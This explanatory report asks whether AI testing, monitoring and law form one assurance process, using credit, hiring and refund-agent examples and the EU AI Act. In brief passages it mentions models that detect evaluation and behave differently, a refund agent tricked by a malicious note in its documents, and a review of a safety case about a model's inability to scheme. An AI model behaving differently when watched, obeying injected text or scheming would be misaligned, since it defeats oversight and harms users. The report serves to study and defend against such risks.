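# Whether pre-release evaluation, post-deployment monitoring and legal governance form one assurance process

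## The three activities and what would make them one process

A high-risk AI application is an AI system whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as a program that helps doctors diagnose disease, drives a car or decides who gets a loan. Three activities limit these harms. In pre-release evaluation, developers and outside reviewers test the system before people use it. In post-deployment monitoring, called post-market monitoring in product law, people measure how the system behaves in use and collect reports of problems. Legal governance consists of binding rules, including liability law, and the regulators and courts that apply them.

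Pre-release evaluation, post-deployment monitoring and legal governance all contribute to assurance, which means producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence in stated claims about a system. But different people do them at different times, and their outputs differ. A test produces a result, monitoring produces a stream of observations, and a regulator or court issues a binding decision. Whether the three form one process depends a good deal on what "one process" means.

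### A credit model from test to court

In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, based on their income, debts and payment history. A bank buys the model and uses it to decide on loan applications. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the glossary of the EU AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, except private individuals.

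The company first trains the model on old loans and tests it on 50,000 others held back from training. Suppose the model puts 5,000 of these in a band with a 5% risk of default, and about 250 of the 5,000 borrowers defaulted. That is a good result, and the company writes it up. For some products the law also requires a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets legal requirements. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, a bank also generally validates a model before first using it, even if the model comes from a vendor who keeps the code and data secret. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the regulators suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. Whoever runs the tests, the result is about one version of the model on one set of past loans.

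Once the bank starts using the model, it can collect a different kind of evidence. From the first week, it can track who applies, what scores they get and how often staff overrule the model. Defaults take longer to appear, and the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Suppose interest rates rise and, two years later, 8% of the loans in the 5% band have defaulted. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. The company could not have tested the model on those loans, because the bank had not made them yet. Somebody still has to judge whether 8% is too high and, if it is, recalibrate the model, rebuild it or stop using it.

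Legal governance produces decisions that the bank must follow. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, July 2025) describes a similar real case against Earnest Operations, a company that used AI models to approve and price student loans. The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group. It also alleged that one input, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop that input and report regularly to the office on its compliance. The settlement left the allegations unproven. But a college's default rate may well help to predict repayment, so a model that used it could pass an accuracy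 test and still get its owner into legal trouble.

The legal standard can also change while the model stays the same. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, from the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives 21 July as the effective date and notes that the agency had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50-year history. On 29 October two organisations sued to stop the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the legal groups representing them. So a lender whose model and test results had not changed faced a different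 federal standard in August than in June, and a court may yet restore the earlier one.

In Europe the standard does not apply yet. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and the rules for that class were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for such systems.

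### What monitoring covers

People who monitor AI systems still lack a common vocabulary. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a document from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US standards agency NIST. They define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system is at least partly in operation. They limit it to the system and the components that directly interact with it, so a survey of how many banks have adopted AI would not count. They distinguish six categories of monitoring, which the table below applies to the invented credit model.

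| Category | What the monitor wants to know | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do about 5% of loans in the 5% band still default? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does every branch get its scores on time, and do the logs survive? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do loan officers understand a score well enough to overrule it? |
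| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a broker coach applicants to game the inputs? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Do refusal letters give the real reasons? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Are whole districts losing access to credit? |

Compliance monitoring comes closest to legal governance and is easily confused with it. A bank that checks its own refusal letters is measuring its compliance, but only a regulator or a court can make a binding decision that the letters broke the law.

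The team developed its categories from papers and workshops. It began with 23 papers and drafted a scheme, partly by comparing its own grouping with ones generated by three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, though the team also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. This method suits a survey of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often monitoring catches a fault. The team presents the difficulties, more than the categories, as its main contribution.

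Rao and colleagues are firm, though, that tests under controlled conditions cannot replace observation in use. Some of their reasons are specific to generative AI, their main interest, which produces text or images. Such a system can respond differently to the same input, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently when they do. These reasons matter little for a conventional credit model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time, but the others still apply. Testers cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model is usually part of a larger system of software and staff that common benchmarks do not measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. Once borrowers learn what raises a score, next year's applicants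 will differ from those in the test data, partly because of the model itself. Testing is still necessary, and Rao and colleagues want monitoring to complement it.

### Linked activities and a single process

People who say that testing, monitoring and law belong together often conflate two claims. The first is that the activities should be linked, so that separate bodies pass evidence to one another and must respond to it. The second is that they should be a single process, in which one plan, one body of evidence and one responsible party cover testing, monitoring and compliance. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

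*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) links the activities through a division of labour, with no one responsible for the whole. Developers track drift and the system's stability, the organisations that adopt it check that it is safe in their own work, and what they learn must feed back into the requirements and tests for the next version. By contrast, the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) covers designs that lean towards a single process. Companies that run many models often move them from development into use through an automated pipeline. In these designs, the pipeline blocks a model until the required evidence is on file, so compliance is checked as part of the release process instead of in a separate review. A high-risk model might need a fairness evaluation, an explainability check and a human sign-off, while a low-risk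 one needs less. Proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are another candidate for the single body of evidence.

US bank guidance only partly combines the three activities. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies describe development, validation and monitoring as parts of one lifecycle, which the bank manages. The law is not part of that lifecycle. The agencies state that failure to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although violations of law and unsafe practices still can. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents that act on their own.

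This report applies the same four questions to each of the later cases so that such different arrangements can be compared. No statute or standard prescribes these questions. They were chosen for this report, and another author might have chosen differently.

1. **Do all stages test the same claims?** The software company tested whether predicted defaults match real ones. The attorney general in the Earnest case cared about who bore the refusals.
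2. **Does test evidence reach those who monitor?** In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), assessment after release partly consists in comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. A bank that never saw the company's test results has nothing to compare its 8% with.
3. **Do findings from use reopen the approval?** The 8% might send the bank back to its decision to use the model, or it might go into a quarterly report that nobody acts on.
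4. **Must someone with power act on them?** A participant in the NIST workshops put it this way: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The three activities are linked if test evidence is passed on to the later ones, findings are passed back to the earlier ones, and someone has to act on those findings, however many bodies share the work. To form a single process, their claims must also match, and one party must be accountable for all three.

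### Reasons for and against integration

The main reason for integration is that the people at each stage lack evidence that others hold. The company knows how it built the credit model but does not see the bank's loans. The bank sees the loans but perhaps not the training data, and a regulator may see neither until complaints arrive. Vadlamani and colleagues find the same pattern across AI auditing: internal teams can usually inspect everything, outside researchers can only try inputs and look at outputs, and users come across failures that nobody tested for. This supports linking the three activities, but the case for making them a single process depends on a further claim, that evidence gets lost wherever one organisation has to hand it to another. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops gave some support for this claim when they complained that companies have little incentive to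 report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A single owner would not have to hand evidence over and could not blame a gap on somebody else.

One argument against integration is that testers, monitors and courts often answer different questions, so pooling their evidence may not bring them closer to agreement. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly predicted a new offence and found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. The same data supported both claims. The two sides disagreed about which standard of fairness should count, and sharing evidence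 would not have settled that. However, different questions do not necessarily need different owners. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) sets out a single framework in which monitors observe, while those responsible for assurance decide whether a system is ready, needs reassessment or should move to another status.

A shared owner may also end up judging its own work. If the company that certified the credit model also ran the monitoring, it would have to announce its own mistake when defaults reached 8%. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to an alternative in drug safety, where regulators run the systems that collect reports of side effects, so the reports do not depend on the goodwill of anyone with something to hide. It is disputed, though, whether the regulator that approved a drug is independent enough to monitor it. Defenders of a single process can answer with what US bank regulators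 call effective challenge, which is critical review by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to force a change. But those reviewers still work for the bank or under contract to it, and the regulators mention misaligned incentives between model developers and validators. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues' team, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

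## Proposals for continuous assurance and updated safety cases

The best argument for a single process is that test evidence goes out of date. The credit model's test result was no longer a good guide to defaults two years later. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on AI agents, calls this evidence decay and points out that it can happen without the system ever failing a release test. It proposes that developers state in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which signals count as warnings and how much retesting must follow. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes basing the interval between certifications on the measured rate at which that kind of evidence decays, rather than on a fixed schedule.

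On this view, an approval is a status that somebody has to maintain. Whoever maintains it needs the original test results, the monitoring data and the power to withdraw the approval. Separate bodies could share all of these, but after every software update they would have to correspond again about which results still count, which a single plan and set of records would avoid.

### R-BED step by step

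*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, sets out a detailed plan for continuous assurance. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published it in November. The method judges a whole configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, in five steps: evaluate, authorize, monitor, challenge and reassess. The worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds up to a limit. A malicious note in the documents it reads might trick it into attempting a larger refund.

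In the evaluation, the team writes down its claims and sets a threshold for each measurable one before testing. One claim is that a check on the company's server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model requests. For this claim, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate must not exceed 0.10. In the first test, testers force 25 attempts and none gets through. With no failures in *n* independent attempts, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 0.137 for 25 attempts. This is above the threshold, so the claim stays "unresolved", which R-BED does not treat as safe. The company then adds a separate authorization service, and a reviewer from outside the build team forces 60 attempts. Again none gets through, the upper end falls to 0.060, and the claim counts as supported for that version and those conditions.

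Next, a named person authorizes the system for a limited period. That person can deploy it, restrict it, escalate the decision, send the system back for repair or stop it. The refund agent gets a restricted pilot on 5% of customer tickets for 30 days. Full deployment has to wait because R-BED treats "no unauthorized refund is ever completed" as an absolute prohibition, and the company has no evidence from realistic use that the agent respects it. If a possible harm is severe or irreversible, such as leaking a customer's account data, the approver must be someone other than the owners of the evaluation and of the business, but may work for the same company. The evidence in such cases cannot come only from the team that built or runs the system.

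During the pilot, staff monitor signals relevant to a stated claim and a stated harm. Monitoring alone cannot show that a safeguard works if nothing has tried to get past it, so independent testers also force failures, including failures of the monitors. In the example, all ten drills lead to a timely intervention, which is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. In the last step, reassessment, the approver renews the authorization or chooses another option. If a severe or irreversible harm has occurred, the default is to stop the system until someone has reviewed it.

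Nobody has to rerun every test all the time. Srivastava separates four kinds of continuing work by how often they happen:

| Activity | When | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an authorization reaches the end of its period | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | Anywhere from continuously to monthly, depending on risk | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold |
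| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a near miss, drift or an expansion of the system's powers | Whether particular evidence still holds |

An Evidence Validity Register connects this work to the approval. For each piece of evidence, it lists the claim, the exact versions tested, the test conditions, an owner, a review date and sometimes a hard expiry date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and how heavily it depends on each. If a test result depends critically on the model, a small patch to the model requires a person to review the result, a minor update requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the result. After a major change, the refund agent's claim about over-limit refunds returns to unresolved, and the approver has to look at the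 authorization again. A drill that does not depend on the model stays valid. No authorization can outlast the hard expiry date of evidence it relies on. Srivastava admits that many small patches could add up to a large change without triggering anything.

Srivastava acknowledges that no part of R-BED has been empirically validated. Software can check some of the core rules, such as those for evidence statuses, but the register, the challenge tests and the monitoring schedule are only proposals. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for future studies. One is that independent challengers find failures that a team's own assessment misses, which is much of the reason for wanting independence. Another is that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. The review periods are also only illustrative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also proposes timing audits by how fast each part of a system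 changes, reports no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

### How a safety case works and how it can stay current

R-BED records its reasoning in fixed fields, whereas a safety case presents reasoning as an argument. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and notes that the British petrochemical, military and railway sectors later adopted them. It contrasts them with compliance checks, which assume that a product is safe if its maker followed the technical standards. A safety case usually has to show that the maker has understood the relevant risks and done enough about them.

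DNV's *AssuranceOps*, a proposal from a company that certifies ships and other equipment, illustrates the parts of a safety case with an autonomous ship. The claim is that the ship can navigate safely in fog. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, that the vision model works in poor visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions. Test results, simulations and monitoring logs supply the evidence. The argument also rests on assumptions, such as that the camera images are as clear as they were in the tests. Wear on a lens could make that assumption false even if the software has not changed.

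A dynamic safety case attaches measurements to its claims and assumptions. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, does this. Each safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim, which counts as violated if the measurement crosses the threshold. Engineers must then find the cause and respond, perhaps by updating the safety case, lowering vehicle speeds or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

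Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply their method to a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. They convert these counts into belief that the claim holds, disbelief and uncertainty. Belief is the number of cones found divided by the total number of cones plus two, which gives 0.956. They calculate disbelief the same way from the missed cones, which gives 0.043, and uncertainty is the remaining 0.001.

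The indicator then checks each video frame during driving. A frame is a violation if the system misses at least half of the cones within range. For example, if some cones hide others and the system misses five out of eight, the frame fails. If the other nine frames in a window of ten pass, belief that the indicator holds is 9/12, or 0.75, and disbelief is 1/12, or 0.083. Adding these ten frames to the test counts would lower belief in the original claim only from 0.9558 to 0.9555. Herd and Heinemann therefore add an immediate penalty that moves belief into disbelief in proportion to the violations, while windows without violations raise confidence only gradually. An operator could set a level of disbelief at which somebody must reconsider the system's use. Herd and Heinemann suggest that regulators may prefer periodic summaries to a live feed.

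Their trial took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A monitor in a real car would need another way to detect what the system had missed. Ratiu and colleagues also point out that an indicator can stay within its limit while the claim is false, that a large safety case has too many claims to measure them all, and that a warning may arrive too late to prevent harm. They propose second-level indicators that flag, for example, any accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. These would improve the next version of the safety case but would not prevent the accident they flag.

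Timing is especially difficult for rare harms. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself and has an approved limit of one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations. By the formula above, confirming that limit would take well over three million operations without an overrun. Denney and Pai therefore also measure the barriers that should prevent an overrun, such as the mechanism that disengages a faulty vision system. They want to catch what they call practical drift, where operators gradually relax safeguards because nothing has gone wrong yet.

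Software updates need a different kind of claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each version's safety with its predecessor's, using dated evidence traceable to earlier versions. This seems practical, but a long series of slightly worse versions could pass unless somebody also compares the newest version with the one originally approved.

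### A single score or an outside certificate

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, from May 2026, proposes a framework in which monitors observe a system and those responsible for assurance decide its status, choosing among five states that range from deployable to blocked. To inform that decision, the paper combines four measurements into a weighted score: how much fairness metrics disagree, how sharply that disagreement changes with the decision threshold, the gap between groups in false positives, and the gap between groups in false negatives.

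The paper tests this on a face recognition model with FairFace, an image dataset. The original model scores 0.48. Retraining it on balanced batches raises the score to 0.71 and moves the model from "escalated governance" to "restricted". Accuracy rises only from 78% to 80%, but the gap in false negatives between groups falls from 0.69 to 0.42, which a check on accuracy alone would have missed. The score itself is less convincing because the paper does not publish its weights, and no single set of positive weights produces all three published scores from the published measurements. A weighted sum also lets a good result on one measurement offset a bad one on another. Srivastava rejects overall scores for this reason, and that seems the safer choice where one kind of failure can do serious harm.

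*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) proposes independent certification of AI systems. It argues that buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so careful developers get little reward for the extra expense. The law would set a minimum, standards would translate it into technical specifications, and independent certifiers would check deployed systems against those specifications. Certificates at higher levels would also require evidence that a system benefits people. The paper compares ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act, and finds none that combines all these elements with a signal that buyers could use.

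They reply to the objection that companies lack the necessary measurements by arguing that leading developers already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. The evidence would therefore be largely shared, but no single party would be responsible for all of testing, monitoring and compliance, so the proposal is for linked activities more than for a single process.

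### Trials on real systems

Nobody has shown the whole loop working on a real system. R-BED's example is invented, the cone detector ran in a simulator, and the face recognition test used a dataset. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes some pieces. SMIRK, an automotive system, combines a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data, and ACR Assess-AI supports monitoring of medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities.

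In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a method of outside assurance on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents that its owner had already withdrawn, and the other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. The team interviewed eleven people who had worked on or with the systems and graded the development process against a table of good practice. The document tool's builders had not adequately consulted its intended users, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to get concrete information about its effects on people. These findings are useful, but the team collected no data on how well either system performed. Because neither was in regular use, the trial could not show whether findings from use would lead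 to an approval being reconsidered. Six outside experts generally thought the method usable, with reservations about cost and incentives.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining a Google DeepMind safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers objected that severe harm does not always require stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million computers.

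The reviewers also wanted the safety case to explain what behaviour would make it invalid, because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was improving some of them. They could not tell whether the company had used the document in its decision to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The review supports the idea that outsiders find faults, although nobody ran a comparable internal review.

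In England, the law requires one safety case from the manufacturer of a digital health tool and another from each National Health Service (NHS) organisation that deploys it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and received replies covering 14,747 deployments. Among deployments with data on safety cases, about 17% had both safety cases and about 70% had no documented assurance. Most of these tools may not use AI, and missing paperwork does not prove that a tool harms patients, but an organisation without a safety case has none to update when something goes wrong.

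### Who could refuse authorization

As designed, R-BED connects the stages well. Testers and monitors work on the same claims, the register keeps test evidence available for later, and a finding made during use can reopen the authorization. It is less clear whether anyone must act on that finding. Srivastava writes that R-BED creates no organisational authority, so the approver has only as much power as the company grants. The company can also make exceptions to the rules if it records a reason, an approver and an expiry date. If the framework is voluntary, the company can stop using it. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues had never worked with an organisation that they could imagine submitting to third-party assurance.

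Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that customers can refuse to buy AI systems that lack a certificate. They cite SOC 2, an audit standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law required it, but it became practically compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it. They hope that public purchasers, insurers and investors will treat AI certificates the same way, but concede that a certificate will have little effect if buyers care only about price and convenience. They also point to Connecticut, which in June 2026 created a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against goals set by the state. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing assurance reports to put companies' reputations at stake.

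The SOC 2 precedent may not carry over to many high-risk applications. A company that buys data storage has a reason to insist on an audit because it suffers if the data leaks, but a bank that buys a credit model does not suffer in the same way when the model wrongly rejects an applicant. Legal requirements are more justified in such cases, though the NHS results suggest that a legal duty is not enough. Oskrochi and colleagues note that each NHS organisation is responsible for its own compliance, with no central monitoring.

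### Rights as measurable claims

Some rights translate quite well into testable claims. In the refund example, testers try 60 times to make the agent disclose one customer's data to another, and it never does. Srivastava would also test human review by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers have no power to block or reverse a decision, the claim that they provide oversight fails outright.

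Discrimination is harder to address. A developer can promise that the gap in false negatives between two groups will stay below 0.05, but no measurement shows that 0.05 is the right limit or, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrated, that false negatives are the right thing to compare. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the political scientists Saari and Mügge, who argue that risk frameworks draw attention to harms that people can define and measure, and away from questions such as who gains and who loses. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose measuring benefits as well and letting affected communities help define them. That would broaden the evidence, but an applicant who thinks a refusal was unlawful still needs a judgment on that particular refusal, and this cannot be derived from an average.

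Srivastava accepts that a system can meet every claim and still cause harm. R-BED records harms to dignity and autonomy by category, without pricing them, and does not let business benefits outweigh an absolute prohibition. Where evidence is too thin for an estimate, the assessor must record an explicit abstention instead of a zero. An unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm blocks full deployment. So a right that nobody knows how to measure could block a system's full deployment, provided somebody had written it down as a claim and classed its violation as severe or irreversible.

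## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Unlike R-BED, the EU AI Act is binding. It legally requires testing, documentation, monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, and public authorities can order a system off the market. Most of these duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a fixed profile of skills. The software vendor is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

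### From risk management to the CE marking

The vendor's work starts with risk management. Article 9 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the vendor to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The vendor must repeat this throughout the tool's life and include any risks that monitoring reveals later. If the tool treated a gap in employment as a bad sign, for example, it would rank many women lower because they took parental leave, which the vendor could have foreseen.

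Before the sale, the vendor must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act does not supply the thresholds. One vendor might let the shortlisting rate for qualified women be up to two percentage points below the rate for qualified men, and another might allow five.

Article 11 requires the vendor to set all this out in technical documentation, finish it before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the intended purpose, the main design choices, the training data, signed and dated test reports, and the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people. The Act originally let small and medium-sized companies provide this information in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

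According to the European Commission's official web page *Article 72*, the documentation must also contain the plan for post-market monitoring. At least on paper, this links testing to monitoring, because the vendor has to decide how it will monitor the tool before anyone uses it, and whoever assesses the documentation sees the test results and the plan together.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 43* covers. Sometimes a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Vendors of hiring tools do this themselves, under a procedure called internal control, as do providers for most other uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, such as education and credit scoring. The exception is biometrics, including some kinds of facial recognition,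 where providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires.

Under internal control, the vendor checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows that the tool complies, and that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that products need for sale in the EU, and registers the tool in an EU database.

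### Monitoring by the vendor and the retailer

Once the tool is on sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The vendor uses this data to check whether the tool still meets the requirements it had to meet before the sale, which include data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An authority that later investigates the tool would check it against the same requirements. So the vendor's testers, its monitors and the regulator all work from one list, although the requirements are so broad that each could interpret them differently.

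The retailer has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must have competent staff oversee the tool, monitor it as the vendor's instructions describe, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Suppose that after eight months the personnel department notices that the tool has shortlisted 20% of qualified men but only 12% of qualified women. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and promptly inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. By then, the retailer may have deleted the logs from the first two months.

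Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaches the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, if one did, and tell the authority. A problem found during use can therefore lead the provider to reverse its own approval of the system without an outside order.

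### Incident reports and orders from the authority

Some findings also count as serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Fundamental rights matter most for a hiring tool, because unlawful discrimination can fall under this heading. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

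| Type of incident | Latest report to the authority |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, such as discrimination by a hiring tool | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and in an ordinary case the vendor must report as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the causes. This restriction is important because a vendor could otherwise patch the software within hours.

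The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that allows authorities to identify harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as a national equality body.

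The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the authority's strongest powers. When an AI system seems to present a risk, the authority evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system and notifies the other member states. Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

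Article 82 requires the authority to order measures if a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the authority finds that the system complies with the Act. Otherwise a vendor could answer every complaint by pointing to its test results. The Act is much stronger here than R-BED, which left it uncertain whether anyone with power would have to act on a finding. Separate laws on product liability and discrimination govern compensation for the rejected applicants.

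### When a change requires a new assessment

The vendor's declaration covers the tool as the vendor assessed it. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the changed version. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the modified system as a new one. However, CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

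A change that the vendor specified in advance does not count as substantial because the first assessment already covered it. Suppose the vendor plans to retrain the tool every year on the latest applications. It describes the method in the technical documentation and commits to releasing a new version only if accuracy stays above 85% and the gap between men and women stays below two points. Reassessing each version within these limits would mostly mean reviewing the same evidence, but a version outside them loses the exemption.

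Article 43 states this exemption for planned changes only for systems that continue to learn in use, but the Act's general definition of "substantial modification" also excludes changes that providers planned for other systems. US regulators allow something similar for AI medical devices through change control plans.

CERRE works through several changes to the hiring tool, and most of them turn out to be hard to classify:

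| Change | Does it require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks its own staff for promotion, adds data on attendance and performance, and has the tool analyse video recordings of candidates | Probably, unless the first assessment covered all this |
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | Unclear: the tool affects more people, but its software is the same and recruitment is still its purpose |
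| The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear: this is routine maintenance, but results may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear: the risks may change although no code or training data has |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which greatly affects accuracy | It depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change |

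The answer also determines who is responsible. If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified tool and must carry out the new assessment. The original vendor must then cooperate, which the Act, since the Omnibus, specifies includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor might continue to monitor the tool as if it were unchanged.

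In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions. CERRE wants routine updates to stay exempt so that companies do not delay improvements for fear of another assessment. The concern is reasonable, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series of papers, would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. CERRE states that these companies are not responsible for the content. It also recognises that many small updates could add up to a large change, the same gap that Srivastava admits in R-BED, and suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on their combined effect.

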